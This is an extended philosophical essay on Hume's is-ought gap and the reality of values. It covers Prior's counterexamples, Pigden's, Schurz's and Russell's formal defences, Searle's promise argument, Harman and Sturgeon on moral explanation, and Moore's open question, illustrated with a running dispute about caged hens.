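Another way to defend Hume's Law is to limit it to plain conclusions about what someone ought to do. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, rejects this with an example credited to the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Let "flurg" mean "do something that one ought not to do in front of children". From "Lauren is in front of children" it follows that Lauren ought not to flurg, which is a plain "ought". The limit also excludes too much. "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup or Ange ought to buy garlic bread" is not a plain "ought", but deriving it from facts alone would surely break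 Hume's Law.

Most people suspect a trick in the tea-drinking arguments, since nobody could use the first one to find out how to treat New Zealanders. Prior noticed this but replied that the same sentence can matter in another argument. Suppose someone believes that anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot, and that all New Zealanders drink tea. That person can infer the "either … or" sentence, and this time the "ought" is not idle. Any repair of Hume's Law therefore has to explain what makes the "ought" idle in one argument and not in another.

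### Replacing the moral words

Pigden proposed a repair in 1989. The first tea-drinking argument remains valid if its conclusion ends "or every New Zealander is a hedgehog", or "or every New Zealander ought *not* to be shot". Pigden calls a word in the conclusion of a valid argument *vacuous* if the argument stays valid whichever word of the same grammatical type replaces it throughout the conclusion. The theorem is that any non-logical word that appears in the conclusion but not in the premises is vacuous.

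To prove this, suppose that a valid argument has "hedgehog" in its conclusion but not in its premises, and that changing "hedgehog" to "hero" makes the argument invalid. Then some interpretation of the words makes the premises true and the "hero" conclusion false. If we change that interpretation only so that "hedgehog" means what "hero" means, the premises are still true because they do not contain "hedgehog", but the original conclusion is now false. The original argument is therefore invalid, which contradicts the assumption.

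Hume's Law becomes the claim that the conclusion of a valid argument can contain a non-vacuous "ought" only if the premises contain an "ought". This version also covers an example that Prior thought was different. From "undertakers are church officers" it follows that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Replacing only one of these "oughts" makes the argument invalid, but they are still vacuous because it stays valid when both are replaced in the same way, as in "if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs".

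The proof works only for words whose meaning logicians allow to vary when testing an argument, such as "hedgehog", and not for words like "or". Many logicians think that "ought" has its own logic, called deontic logic, which usually includes the law that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. A law of logic follows from any premises, including purely factual ones. The "ought" in this law is not vacuous, because replacing it with "possible" would produce the false claim that it is never both possible that something happens and possible that it doesn't. Pigden replies that there are no such laws of logic. Some moralities contain tragic dilemmas, in which people ought to do what they also ought not to do, and he thinks these moralities may be mistaken but don't contradict themselves. This is a reasonable objection to particular deontic logics, but it would be better if Hume's Law did not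 depend on there being no logic of "ought".

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proved a version in 1997 that does not depend on this. Pigden explains in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that Schurz keeps the meaning of "ought" fixed and replaces what falls within its scope, the part of the sentence it governs. If the premises of a valid argument contain no "ought", whatever falls within the scope of an "ought" in the conclusion can be replaced and the argument will still be valid. So if someone could derive "if power necessarily corrupts, we ought to avoid power" from facts alone, they could also derive "if power necessarily corrupts, we ought *not* to avoid power". Facts alone therefore never yield an "ought" that favours one course of action over its opposite.

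Schurz's theorem assumes that the logic contains no *bridge principles*, which are laws connecting what ought to be with what is or could be. The most familiar is that "ought" implies "can". Schurz also examined logics that include both this principle and the principle that whatever must be the case ought to be the case. Some "oughts" then follow from facts, but they are useless in practice, because whenever the premises imply that something ought to happen in certain circumstances, they also imply that it does happen in those circumstances.

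In *Reply to Critics*, Maitzen argues that both repairs beg the question. On Pigden's account, the "either … or" sentence is not moral as the conclusion of the first argument, but is moral as a premise of the second. Maitzen objects that whether a sentence counts as moral cannot depend on the argument it appears in. If defenders of Hume's Law classify sentences by their role in is-ought arguments, it is unimpressive that no counterexample survives. Maitzen would count the "either … or" sentence as non-moral everywhere, and accept that moral conclusions can follow from non-moral premises. Maitzen admits the awkward result that "slavery is unjust or nothing is unjust" also counts as non-moral.

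The objection doesn't affect the two theorems, because they are about which words are replaceable and don't require anyone to classify sentences as moral. But it makes it less clear that the theorems vindicate Hume. A better defence would give each sentence the same classification in every argument.

### Russell's barrier theorem

Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, offers a defence of this kind. It uses *models*, which are simplified pictures of how things are and could be. A model has a set of worlds, each of which is a way things could be. One of them is the actual world. The model also specifies what is true at each world, and picks out at least one world as ideal, or "superb" in Russell's terminology. If S is the set of ideal worlds, then

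"it ought to be that *p*" is true if and only if *p* is true at every world in S.

Something is permissible if it is true at some world in S, and possible if it is true at any world in the model.

If we change which worlds are ideal and leave the rest of the model alone, "the hens are in cages" will not change from true to false, but "the hens ought to be in cages" might. Russell calls a sentence *normative* if there is at least one model in which it is true but would become false if only the ideal worlds changed. A set of premises is normative if the same holds of the premises taken together. A sentence can contain the word "ought" without being normative. For example, "either the farm ought to close or it is not the case that it ought to close" is true whichever worlds are ideal.

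The theorem is that a normative conclusion follows from non-normative premises only if, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true no matter which worlds are ideal.

To prove it, suppose that the "unless" condition fails. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and some change in which worlds are ideal makes the conclusion false. The premises are not normative, so they are still true after the change. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the conclusion does not follow.

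A model with three worlds is enough to test Prior's arguments:

| World | Is tea-drinking common in England? | Is every New Zealander shot? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | No | No |
| C | No | Yes |

Any one, two or all three of the worlds may be ideal, so there are seven possible sets of ideal worlds. "Every New Zealander ought to be shot" is true only if C is the sole ideal world.

If A is the actual world, the premise of Prior's first argument is true on all seven choices, because tea-drinking is common at A, and so the "either … or" conclusion is true on all seven too. The conclusion is still normative, because its truth depends on which worlds are ideal when B is the actual world. Tea-drinking is not common at B, so the conclusion is true there if C alone is ideal and false if A is ideal. The argument therefore leads from a non-normative premise to a normative conclusion, but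 it meets the "unless" condition, because wherever tea-drinking is common, the conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal.

If B is the actual world and C the only ideal one, both premises of the second argument are true, and so is the conclusion that every New Zealander ought to be shot. If A is the ideal world instead, tea-drinking is still not common, but the "either … or" premise is false. Taken together, the premises are therefore normative, so the argument does not derive an "ought" from an "is". Russell's solution counts the mixed sentence as normative in both arguments, which avoids Maitzen's complaint.

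The "unless" condition weakens the theorem more than it may seem to. If the premises stay true through every change of ideals, so does anything that follows from them. Every valid argument from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion therefore meets the condition, and the theorem cannot rule any of them out. It does show that in all these arguments, once the premises are true, the choice of ideals makes no difference to the conclusion. Singer reaches a similar view by different reasoning, holding that such arguments are valid but cannot advance anyone's inquiry into what ought to be the case.

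Ruth needs an argument that advances the inquiry. All the facts about the shed can hold in a model where such farms stay open in the ideal worlds. Her conclusion that the farm ought to close is false in that model, so it does not follow from the facts.

### "Ought" implies "can"

The philosopher George Mavrodes raised a different problem in 1964. Many philosophers accept that "someone ought to do something" entails "they can do it". If so, "Ruth cannot free every caged hen in the country tonight" entails that it is not the case that she ought to. This seems to derive a conclusion about Ruth's duties from a fact about her abilities.

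Russell accepts that Mavrodes's argument is valid and that its conclusion is normative. Russell thinks it wouldn't help to say that denying a duty is not a normative claim, because similar reasoning leads to the conclusion that whatever is bound to happen is permissible, which denies nothing. In the models, ideal worlds are always possible worlds. If there is no possible world where Ruth frees all the hens, there is no ideal world where she does, whichever worlds are ideal. The argument therefore meets the "unless" condition.

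Pigden denies that "ought" implies "can" is a truth of logic. Martin Luther held that God necessarily foreknows everything, which implies that people necessarily do whatever they do. He also held that God's law forbids some of what they do, so he believed that people have duties they cannot fulfil. Luther may have been badly wrong, but it is hard to believe he was contradicting himself. If Pigden is right, the principle is a moral claim, and Mavrodes's argument needs it as an extra premise. Hume's Law holds on both accounts, but for different reasons.

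Russell's theorem replaced an earlier one, proved with the logician Greg Restall, that had no "unless" condition. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, found two faults in the earlier theorem. The first was that "it is necessary that A" entails "it is obligatory that A", because whatever is true at every world is true at the ideal ones. The premise counted as descriptive and the conclusion as normative, so the entailment was a counterexample to the unqualified law.

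Vranas thought the second fault more serious. The earlier theorem counted a sentence as normative only if, in *every* model where it was true, a change of ideals could make it false. "Every citizen ought to vote" fails this test because it is trivially true in a model without citizens, whatever the ideals. The theorem therefore did not apply to a typical moral claim. The newer definition requires only one such model, and a model with a single citizen who votes at some worlds but not at others is enough. The "unless" condition fixes the first fault.

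### Searle's promise

In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from an "is" by starting with a promise. In outline, the derivation runs:

1. A man tells his neighbour that he hereby promises to pay him five dollars.
2. The man has promised to pay his neighbour five dollars.
3. He has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. He is under an obligation to pay.
5. He ought to pay.

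The first line reports what someone said, and the second follows in normal circumstances, when he isn't, for example, acting in a play. Searle thought the later steps depend on what promising is, and that anyone who doesn't see that a promise creates an obligation hasn't understood the word. Pigden points out that, even if this is right, the derivation doesn't threaten Hume's Law as a claim about logic, because it relies on the meanings of words, like the argument about Fritz the bachelor. It would, however, refute the stronger claim that no definitions can take us from facts to duties.

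The philosophers James and Judith Thomson objected to the last part of the derivation. If the man's money is all that can save a relative from destitution, perhaps he ought not to pay his neighbour. The conclusion holds only if other things are equal, and the Thomsons argued that saying they are equal is itself a moral judgement, because it means that nothing cancels or outweighs the promise. Pigden thinks this objection doesn't go far enough, because Searle could fall back on the conclusion that *if* nothing cancels or outweighs the promise, the man ought to pay. That would still be a real moral claim derived from a fact about what someone said.

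Hare found the hidden premise at an earlier step, in the move from promising to having an obligation. He objected that someone can understand promising and still reject the whole practice. William Godwin came close to doing so in 1793, when he argued that whether I ought to do what I promised depends on whether it is just, not on my having promised it. This view is eccentric, but Godwin plainly knew what a promise was. So "promises create obligations" is not true simply because of what the words mean.

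Pigden makes the same point with a duel. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of deliberate deception and refused to apologise, so Wellington challenged him. Under the rules of duelling, the challenge obliged Winchelsea to apologise or fight, so he ought to have done one or the other. This argument has the same steps as Searle's, but many people who understood the rules of duelling thought the practice barbaric. They could agree that Winchelsea ought to fight or apologise *according to the rules of duelling* and deny that he really ought to. Likewise, the promise implies only that the man ought to pay according to the rules of promising. To reach a moral "ought", Searle needs the further premise that people morally ought to follow those rules.

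Searle answered examples of this kind by arguing that nobody can have an obligation without in some way accepting it, and Winchelsea had accepted nothing. Pigden replies that people throughout history have believed in obligations they never agreed to. Hume described subjects all over the world who thought they were born owing obedience to a prince. These subjects understood the word "obligation", even though they may have been wrong about politics.

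Hume also tried to supply the premise that Searle lacks. He defined a virtue as something that informed and impartial spectators approve of, and he thought they approve of keeping promises. Pigden accepts that moral conclusions could be derived from facts if this definition were correct, but he argues that it isn't, because such a spectator could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue. Other definitions might do better, although G. E. Moore's "open question" argument is meant to show that none could.

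### What the gap leaves open

Barriers like Hume's also exist in areas where nobody suspects a difference between fact and value. Russell proves that claims about particular things do not entail universal claims, and that claims about the past do not entail claims about the future, with exceptions like those for "ought". There is also a barrier between sentences that contain words like "I" and "here" and sentences that don't. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's 2023 book of the same name, illustrates the first barrier with the Cambridge spies. In a model where the only spies are Burgess and Maclean, "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" and "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" are both true. The first stays true however many other spies we add, but the second becomes false once we add Blunt and Cairncross, who stayed in Britain.

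Prior's trick also works against these barriers. "Moore was an Apostle", meaning a member of a Cambridge discussion society, entails "Either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate catastrophe". If this second sentence is about the future, then a sentence about the past entails a sentence about the future. If it isn't, then combining it with the premise that Moore was *not* an Apostle entails that there will be a climate catastrophe, though neither premise is about the future.

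Nobody concludes from these barriers that universal claims, or claims about the future, are not factual. Pigden argues that it would be just as mistaken to conclude from Hume's Law that value claims are not factual, because the barriers exist for essentially the same reasons. People who believe in value facts therefore do not need to attack Hume's Law.

Someone might still argue that the gap is best explained by the view that moral judgements express attitudes. Pigden replies with a simpler explanation, that valid arguments in general introduce new subject matter only vacuously. He once worried that Schurz's theorem might revive the argument, because the theorem seemed to depend on something special about "ought". But he later pointed out that it also covers phrases such as "Ruth believes that", and nobody thinks that reports of belief are non-factual.

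Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, doubt that proofs using models are neutral between theories of value. They criticise Singer's version and the one by Restall and Russell, but their worry also applies to Russell's later theorem, because it too lets the ideals vary while the facts stay the same. Some philosophers think that the concept of morality limits how far ideals can vary. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, hold that it is a conceptual truth that torturing people merely for having inconvenienced you is wrong. If they are right, and the models respect this truth, no change of ideals could make the claim false, so by Russell's definition it would not be normative, although it is obviously a moral claim.

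A defender can answer that logic should ignore such conceptual truths. The theorem then holds, but only for what follows by logic alone, and Woods and Maguire find that kind of gap between "is" and "ought" uninteresting. They show that a parallel proof works if we replace the norms in Singer's models with a favourite octopus. A logical barrier doesn't settle Maguire's question about grounding, whether moral facts are identical with natural ones, or whether descriptive evidence can support moral claims.

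Singer separates the claim about inference from the deeper claim that descriptive facts do not fix normative ones. If the deeper claim were true, a creator who had settled every descriptive fact about the world would still have to decide what was good and bad in it. The logical results do not establish the deeper claim, and most philosophers believe something close to its opposite. They accept supervenience, the view that two things cannot differ in value without differing descriptively. Pigden thinks supervenience is compatible with Hume's Law, even though it suggests that the facts about the shed necessitate its badness. "If animals suffer like this, that is bad" might be a necessary truth without being a truth of logic. So the suffering in the shed might be necessarily bad, although Ruth could never deduce its badness from the descriptive facts alone. If she knows that it is bad, she must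 know it in some other way.

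## If only objective reality exists, what becomes of values?

Ruth can't know that the suffering is bad, by any method, if there is nothing of that kind to know. A short argument about what exists seems to settle whether there is:

1. Everything that exists is part of objective reality.
2. So if values exist, they are part of objective reality.
3. So values are either objective facts or nothing.

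People can draw opposite conclusions from this argument. Someone who is sure that values exist will conclude that they are objective facts, and someone who is sure that objective reality contains no values will conclude that there aren't any. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Values Are Facts* that values are one more kind of fact. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg argues in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009) that nothing is really right or wrong. Neither of them sets out the argument in these steps.

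### Values as facts about creatures

Hanson counts a wide range of things as facts, including where every particle is at every moment, what people observe, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. He also includes what he calls abstractions, such as temperatures, planets and explosions. An exact arrangement of particles doesn't imply a temperature at a point, but there are standard ways to estimate one from it, and Hanson counts the result as a fact.

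Utilities are abstractions too. The decision model described earlier starts from a decider's utilities and beliefs and works out what the decider will do. Hanson works backwards, looking for the utilities and beliefs that best fit what a creature does or thinks. He arrives at three kinds of value fact:

- *Values in action* are the utilities that best fit what a creature does, or would do in other circumstances.
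- *Values in attitudes* are the utilities that best fit how it thinks about possible actions, for example with approval or wariness.
- *Normative values* are the utilities that best fit what a community encourages and discourages through its norms.

A person's choices, his feelings about them, and his community's attitudes can differ. A man might buy the cheapest eggs every week and feel ashamed of it, while living in a village where nobody cares which eggs he buys.

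Hanson points out that facts bear on one another. Someone who wonders whether they would approve of an action can check their gut feeling against their own past actions, other people's judgments of similar actions, and the history that shaped their mind. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't resolve Ruth and Paul's disagreement about the hens, because they already agree about all these facts. Both know that Ruth's actions fit a large utility for the hens' welfare and that Paul's do not. They also know what each of them approves of and what the neighbours would say.

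They disagree because Hanson's facts are all about what creatures value, not what is worth valuing. Ann may know that she values beating her brother at chess and still wonder, after thirty years, whether it was worth valuing. A commenter on Hanson's essay suspected him of confusing facts about what people value, which any sensible view accepts, with facts about what is really valuable.

Hanson expects some people to say that by "values" they mean "true real values", which have no connection with his three kinds. He isn't sure what they could mean by this. If they mean the acts that people might agree are actually good, that looks to him like another attitude towards acts.

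This reply confuses an attitude with what it is about. Thinking that the Earth is round is a state of mind, but the shape of the Earth isn't. Similarly, that Ruth thinks the suffering is bad is a fact about her, but it doesn't follow that its badness would be too. Hanson may be right that there is no further fact, but his uncertainty about what people mean is a weak argument for that.

The way people talk about learning suggests that they do mean something more. Maxwell (1999), in *Are there Objective Values?*, points out that many of Bach's contemporaries heard his music as dry exercises. Later listeners who love it need not know any more neutral facts about it, but Maxwell thinks they have discovered qualities that the earlier listeners missed. If there were only preferences, we could say that tastes had changed but not that anyone had learned anything.

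Hanson could reply that these listeners learned what they approve of after more listening, which is a fact about their attitudes. But on that view, someone who comes to find Bach dry after years of listening has learned just as much. Maxwell's example is good evidence that people distinguish worth from preference, but weaker evidence that worth exists, because a mere change of taste might also feel like a discovery.

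### Wittgenstein's book of all the facts

Wittgenstein's *Lecture on Ethics* (1965) separates two uses of words such as "good" and "right". In the relative use, people measure something against a goal or standard they have already fixed. The right road to Grantchester is the one that gets you there soonest, and a good runner covers a certain distance in a certain time. These judgements are statements of fact. The absolute use does not depend on any such goal or standard.

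He illustrates the difference with two conversations. In the first, someone tells Wittgenstein that he plays tennis badly, and he answers that he knows, but doesn't want to play any better. The critic can only say that this is all right. In the second, Wittgenstein has told a preposterous lie. Someone tells him that he is behaving like a beast, and he answers that he knows, but doesn't want to behave any better. Anyone would reply that he *ought* to want to behave better. Ruth wants to say the same to Paul.

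Wittgenstein then imagines an omniscient person writing a book that records every movement of every body in the world and every state of mind of every human being who ever lived. The book would contain every relative judgement of value, but no absolute ones and nothing that logically implied one. A murder would appear on the same level as the fall of a stone. Adding people's feelings would not supply an absolute judgement, because the book already records the rage of those who heard about the murder as another fact. The book would also contain all three of Hanson's kinds of value.

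Wittgenstein concludes that sentences about absolute value are nonsense, because people who use them are trying to go beyond the world and beyond meaningful language. He adds that he deeply respects this tendency and would never ridicule it. He does not conclude that murder is acceptable.

A book that records only bodies and minds does not logically imply an ethical judgement, as Hume's Law would lead us to expect. But Wittgenstein also holds that this book would contain every true proposition, which anyone who thinks it is true that the murder was wrong will deny. In support, he argues that an absolutely right road would be one that everybody who saw it would, by logical necessity, have to take or be ashamed of not taking. No state of affairs, he says, has that kind of power over people. He is surely right about that, but his standard is very high, because people often ignore good reasons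 and feel no shame. The suffering in the shed could give Paul a reason to object to it even if that reason never moved him.

### Does physics leave room for values?

Rosenberg thinks that if a complete scientific account of the world has no place for values, there are none. He holds that the world consists of fermions and bosons, the two families of elementary particle, and whatever they can make up, and that the facts about these particles fix all the other facts. He trusts physics this far because its success in prediction and technology would otherwise be an inexplicable coincidence. Physics has done without purposes since Newton, and Darwin explained how blind variation and natural selection produce the appearance of purpose in living things. Rosenberg thinks no norms could exist independently of us in such a world.

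Rosenberg also argues that the core morality nearly everyone shares must have spread by natural selection, and that if it is also correct, this can't be a coincidence. Either it is correct because it helped our ancestors survive, or it spread because it was correct. He rejects the first explanation because racist and patriarchal norms may also have helped our ancestors survive, which does nothing to justify them. He rejects the second because selection favours beliefs that help organisms leave descendants, whether or not the beliefs are true, and it has left people with mistaken intuitions about physics. He concludes that our shared morality only *feels* right. He calls his view "nice nihilism" because selection mostly made people cooperative, and he hopes that this will last.

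If the evolutionary argument works, people would have had their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. That is a reason to doubt that anyone knows moral truths, but it doesn't show that there are none.

Nihilism also does not follow from the claim that physical facts fix all the others, because a fact fixed by other facts is still a fact. Temperature does not appear in the basic laws that govern particles, yet a kettle has a temperature, which is fixed by the motion of its molecules. Money is even further from physics, since a physicist could describe every atom in a banknote without discovering what it will buy. The note is money because people accept it in payment, and someone who runs out of money really is poor. In a comment on Rosenberg's essay, Michael McKenna accuses him of reasoning like someone who thinks that a car cannot go fast because none of its parts can.

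Tom Clark gives a similar reply in the Center for Naturalism's *Is Naturalism Nihilistic?*. People and their projects are as real as particles, because we need them in our best explanations, and norms are as real as the people who depend on them. But Clark agrees with Rosenberg that no norms exist independently of what people need and want. He argues that if you want to get along with others, as you probably do, you should generally behave morally. A reader objected that a nihilist can accept all this, since nihilists deny only that shared values have a rational basis. Clark answered that nobody has shown that a deeper basis is possible, so shared desires give values all the basis they could have. This leaves Clark closer to Rosenberg than the tone of the exchange suggests. Paul lacks the desire that would make the hens matter to him, and Clark can appeal only to other things Paul wants,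 such as the good opinion of people like Ruth.

Money is also an awkward model for a defender of Ruth, since it exists only because people treat it as money. If badness were like that, the suffering would be bad only while enough people minded it, and Ruth thinks it would be bad even if nobody did. Temperature is a better model, since it doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. But we have good reason to believe in temperature because it explains things, such as why the kettle boils and why it burns your hand, and it is less clear what the badness of suffering explains.

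### Does wrongness explain anything?

In *Ethics and observation*, a chapter of his 1977 book *The Nature of Morality*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that moral facts do not seem to explain anything we observe. In one of the two cases he compares, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes both the physicist's training and a proton that caused the trail. If the training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton.

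If you come round a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you think at once that this is wrong. To explain why you think so, we need to mention the cat, the fire and your moral sensibility, but it doesn't seem to help to add that what the children are doing really *is* wrong. A moral principle may explain why burning the cat is wrong, but Harman argues that it does not explain why you think so. Mathematics is in a better position because scientists need it to explain what they see, even though nobody can see the number twelve.

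Harman did not think that this proved nihilism. Facts about the average American citizen don't explain what we observe either, but they are still facts because we can define them exactly in terms of individual Americans. Nobody can define colours that exactly in physical terms, but we still mention them because they simplify explanations, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Moral facts might also turn out to be complicated natural facts, but Harman worried that nobody has an exact definition of them and that they don't seem useful in explanations.

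Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral explanations* (1985) that moral facts often do explain things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the test his reply relies on. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining something, then the thing would have happened even if the assumption had been false. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, then, given supervenience, they must have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat. You would then probably not have thought that they were doing wrong, so the wrongness is relevant to explaining your thought. Sturgeon argued in the same way that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved.

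Harman may have had a different test in mind, in which the fire, the cat and the children's motives stay the same and only the wrongness disappears. You would still think the children were doing wrong. Sturgeon granted this but pointed out that ethics does no worse than physics on this test either. If physics were so badly mistaken that these trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still think a proton had gone by.

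Some will still feel that the cruelty explains your thought completely, so the wrongness adds nothing to the explanation. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare answer with the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being red is still relevant, especially if the pigeon pecks at anything red. The slides also question Harman's assumption that a fact must explain whatever counts as evidence for it. Staying out too long in the sun today is evidence that you will have sunburn tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn doesn't explain why you stayed out. This is a good counterexample, but we know that sun causes sunburn because we have seen it happen. We have no similar record of badness following cruelty unless we already trust some of our moral judgements.

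Sturgeon's reply works well as a defence, but it gives no independent support to any particular value. He assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and he relies on ordinary views about what they are when he applies the test. A sadist could apply the same test and say that if the children had not been doing something good, they would not have been burning the cat, and the sadist would not have admired them. Paul can likewise explain Ruth's reaction by the hens' pain and her sympathy for them. Ruth could accept that explanation and still say that her sympathy is the right response.

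Nagel (1979), replying to the philosopher J. L. Mackie in *The Limits of Objectivity*, rejects Harman's kind of demand. He argues that claims about what people have reason to do are normative, not hypotheses about why things happen. Anyone who counts as real only what the best explanations require has already assumed that there are no irreducibly normative truths. Dworkin, in *Justice for Hedgehogs*, holds that theories about what entities the universe contains have nothing to do with how to live, and that someone who thinks it makes no difference how they live needs an ethical reason for that view.

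Both are right that the demand isn't neutral. But explanation is one of the main ways we tell real things from imaginary ones, so anyone who gives it up for values needs another way to tell which values are real.

### What an impersonal description leaves out

Hanson and Rosenberg both picture a world that we could describe completely without taking anyone's point of view. David Lewis (1979) gives an example that challenges this picture in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods live in the same world and know everything about what it is like. One showers manna from the tallest mountain, and the other hurls thunderbolts from the coldest. Neither knows which of the two he is.

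Lewis defines a proposition as a set of possible worlds, roughly those in which it is true. Learning a proposition therefore narrows down which world you are in, and the gods already know exactly which world they are in. Yet a god who realised "I am the one on the tallest mountain" would learn something. Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in correctly ascribing a property to oneself, rather than in knowing a proposition. He borrows another example from the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the library at Stanford. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is.

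So someone can know every impersonal fact and still not know everything. But the example of the gods does not show that an impersonal description leaves out anything in the world. The description already includes the god on the tallest mountain, his manna and even his ignorance. He only needs to learn which god he is.

Nagel takes up a similar puzzle. A description of the world from no point of view could include a person called Thomas Nagel, but it is hard to see how it could include the fact that *he* is Thomas Nagel. On his account, each person has an "objective self" that can think of the world as having no centre. "I am Thomas Nagel" means that the self thinking of the world this way also sees it through one particular person's eyes, and an impersonal description can include that fact.

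Nagel uses conscious experience to argue that an impersonal view leaves out something real. He treats objectivity as a method of understanding, in which we step back from our own view of something and form a new picture of the world that includes that view. Physicists have taken this method a long way by leaving out how things look, smell and taste. But Nagel says we could have a very full objective account of a cockroach's sense of taste and still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. He thinks it would be absurd to deny that the taste is real, so he concludes that some of reality is not objective reality.

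The argument at the start of this section therefore depends on what "objective" means. If it means "real regardless of what anyone thinks", then the taste of the eggs is objective, and so, presumably, is everything else that exists. The premise that everything is part of objective reality is then nearly trivial and gives us no reason to expect values to be missing. If "objective" means "fully understandable without taking any particular point of view", the premise is much stronger, but the taste of the eggs is a counterexample.

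Rosenberg can resist the counterexample because he is willing to give up much more than values. In the same essay he denies that there are enduring selves, or that anyone's thoughts are about anything. Another commentator, Michael Gillespie, complained that, if so, the essay could not mean what it appeared to mean.

### Could value be missing in the same way?

A defender of Ruth might hope that badness is real but absent from an impersonal description, like the taste of the eggs or "I am on the tallest mountain". The comparison has some merit. Russell derives Hume's Law from a general theorem that also covers "I" claims, and uses a version of the two gods to explain why "I" claims do not follow from impersonal ones. "I am the angry god" is true when one god says it and false when the other does, so it cannot follow from premises that are true for both. "I" claims also matter for action, as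 "ought" claims do, since a god who means to visit the other needs to know which mountain he is on.

But the gods are a poor model for Ruth and Paul. If the god on the tallest mountain believes that he lives on the coldest, anyone looking at the two mountains could tell that he is mistaken. Ruth and Paul have no agreed way to find out which of them is mistaken, or whether either is. And when one god says "I throw manna" and the other says "I throw thunderbolts", they are not disagreeing, because each is talking about himself. Ruth thinks that she and Paul are contradicting each other, but if "the suffering is bad" worked the same way, it could be true when she said it and false when he did, without any contradiction.

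The taste of the eggs is a better comparison, because pain also has a feel that a physiologist's description leaves out. But Ruth and Paul agree about what the hens feel, so adding the feel to the description does not end their dispute. Perhaps Paul can't really know what the pain is like, because anyone who did would mind it. But that claim needs an argument, since a skilled torturer seems to know very well what the victim feels and not mind it.

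Nagel thinks the badness of pain is still present in the impersonal view. Someone who had *only* a picture of the world from nowhere could not tell whether anything had value. But we also know how things matter to people, ourselves included, and we can ask which of these apparent values still seem right when we step back. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller. The man asks how the pain of the patient groaning in the next bed could give him any reason to want *that* patient to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the other patient's pain is just as awful and its awfulness gives the man a reason to want it relieved. He also says that someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is unreasonable, even if the preference involves no contradiction or false expectation. He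 would presumably say the same about Paul.

Nagel admits that he finds the badness of pain self-evident and struggles to support it with anything more certain. He grants that pain could logically give a reason only to the person who feels it, or to nobody. But he thinks that once we allow that there might be reasons that hold from an impersonal standpoint, pain is such an obvious example that anyone who denies it owes us an explanation. Paul will answer that he owes nothing until someone shows that such reasons exist. Their dispute has then shifted from what the universe contains to who has the burden of proof.

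Nagel thinks that an impersonal view misses some values. He doesn't believe people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping are irrational, but he can't see the point of it from outside their system of values. But values like these need not make any claim on other people, whereas Ruth thinks the hens' suffering makes a claim on Paul.

### Which terminal values to hold

Even if the argument from objective reality is sound and values are objective facts, the argument doesn't tell anyone what those facts are. The hens' pain might or might not be bad, and Paul could accept the argument and still maintain that the facts support his view. Hanson's three kinds of value fact wouldn't settle that question either. If Ruth learned that everyone in the county shared Paul's indifference, she would still have to decide whether to share it.

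Suppose instead that there are no facts about value. Then it is not a fact that Ruth ought to care about the hens, or that she ought to stop caring. Indifference has no better support than concern, though people sometimes reason that they should not mind what happens because nothing matters objectively. That "should" is itself a claim about value, so it is not a fact either.

The argument could still change what some people want. A man might want to preserve a ritual for its own sake, but only because he believes it is sacred whatever anyone thinks of it. If he came to believe that nothing is sacred in that way, he might stop wanting to preserve it. Ruth can ask whether her concern for the hens depends on a belief of this kind. If she would still want their suffering to stop after deciding that nothing is objectively bad, she can go to the planning meeting without first settling what exists.

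## Could values be facts about nature?

Naturalists about value think Ruth could discover that the hens' suffering is bad much as a vet discovers that a hen is ill. They then have to say which natural fact the badness of the suffering is. G. E. Moore thought every answer would fail for the same reason, and naturalists have been replying to him for more than a century.

### Moore's open question

Moore gives the argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* puts it schematically, letting N be any natural property that someone offers as a definition of "good", such as being pleasant. The argument then runs:

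1. If "good" meant the same as "N", nobody who understood both words could seriously ask, "This is N, but is it good?" It would be like asking whether a bachelor is married.
2. For every N, people who understand both words can seriously ask this.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as "N".
4. So goodness is not the property N.

Moore tries the test on a fairly sophisticated definition, that good things are the things we desire to desire. We can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and this doesn't seem to be the same as asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore allows that everything we desire to desire may in fact be good. But we can understand someone who doubts this, so he concludes that we must have two notions in mind. The same test works for other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes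 that "It maximizes pleasure, but is it right?" is just as open a question.

Step 3 works only if a correct definition looks obvious to everyone who knows the words, and often it doesn't. People who use the word "knowledge" every day argue about how to define it, but their doubts don't show that every definition is wrong.

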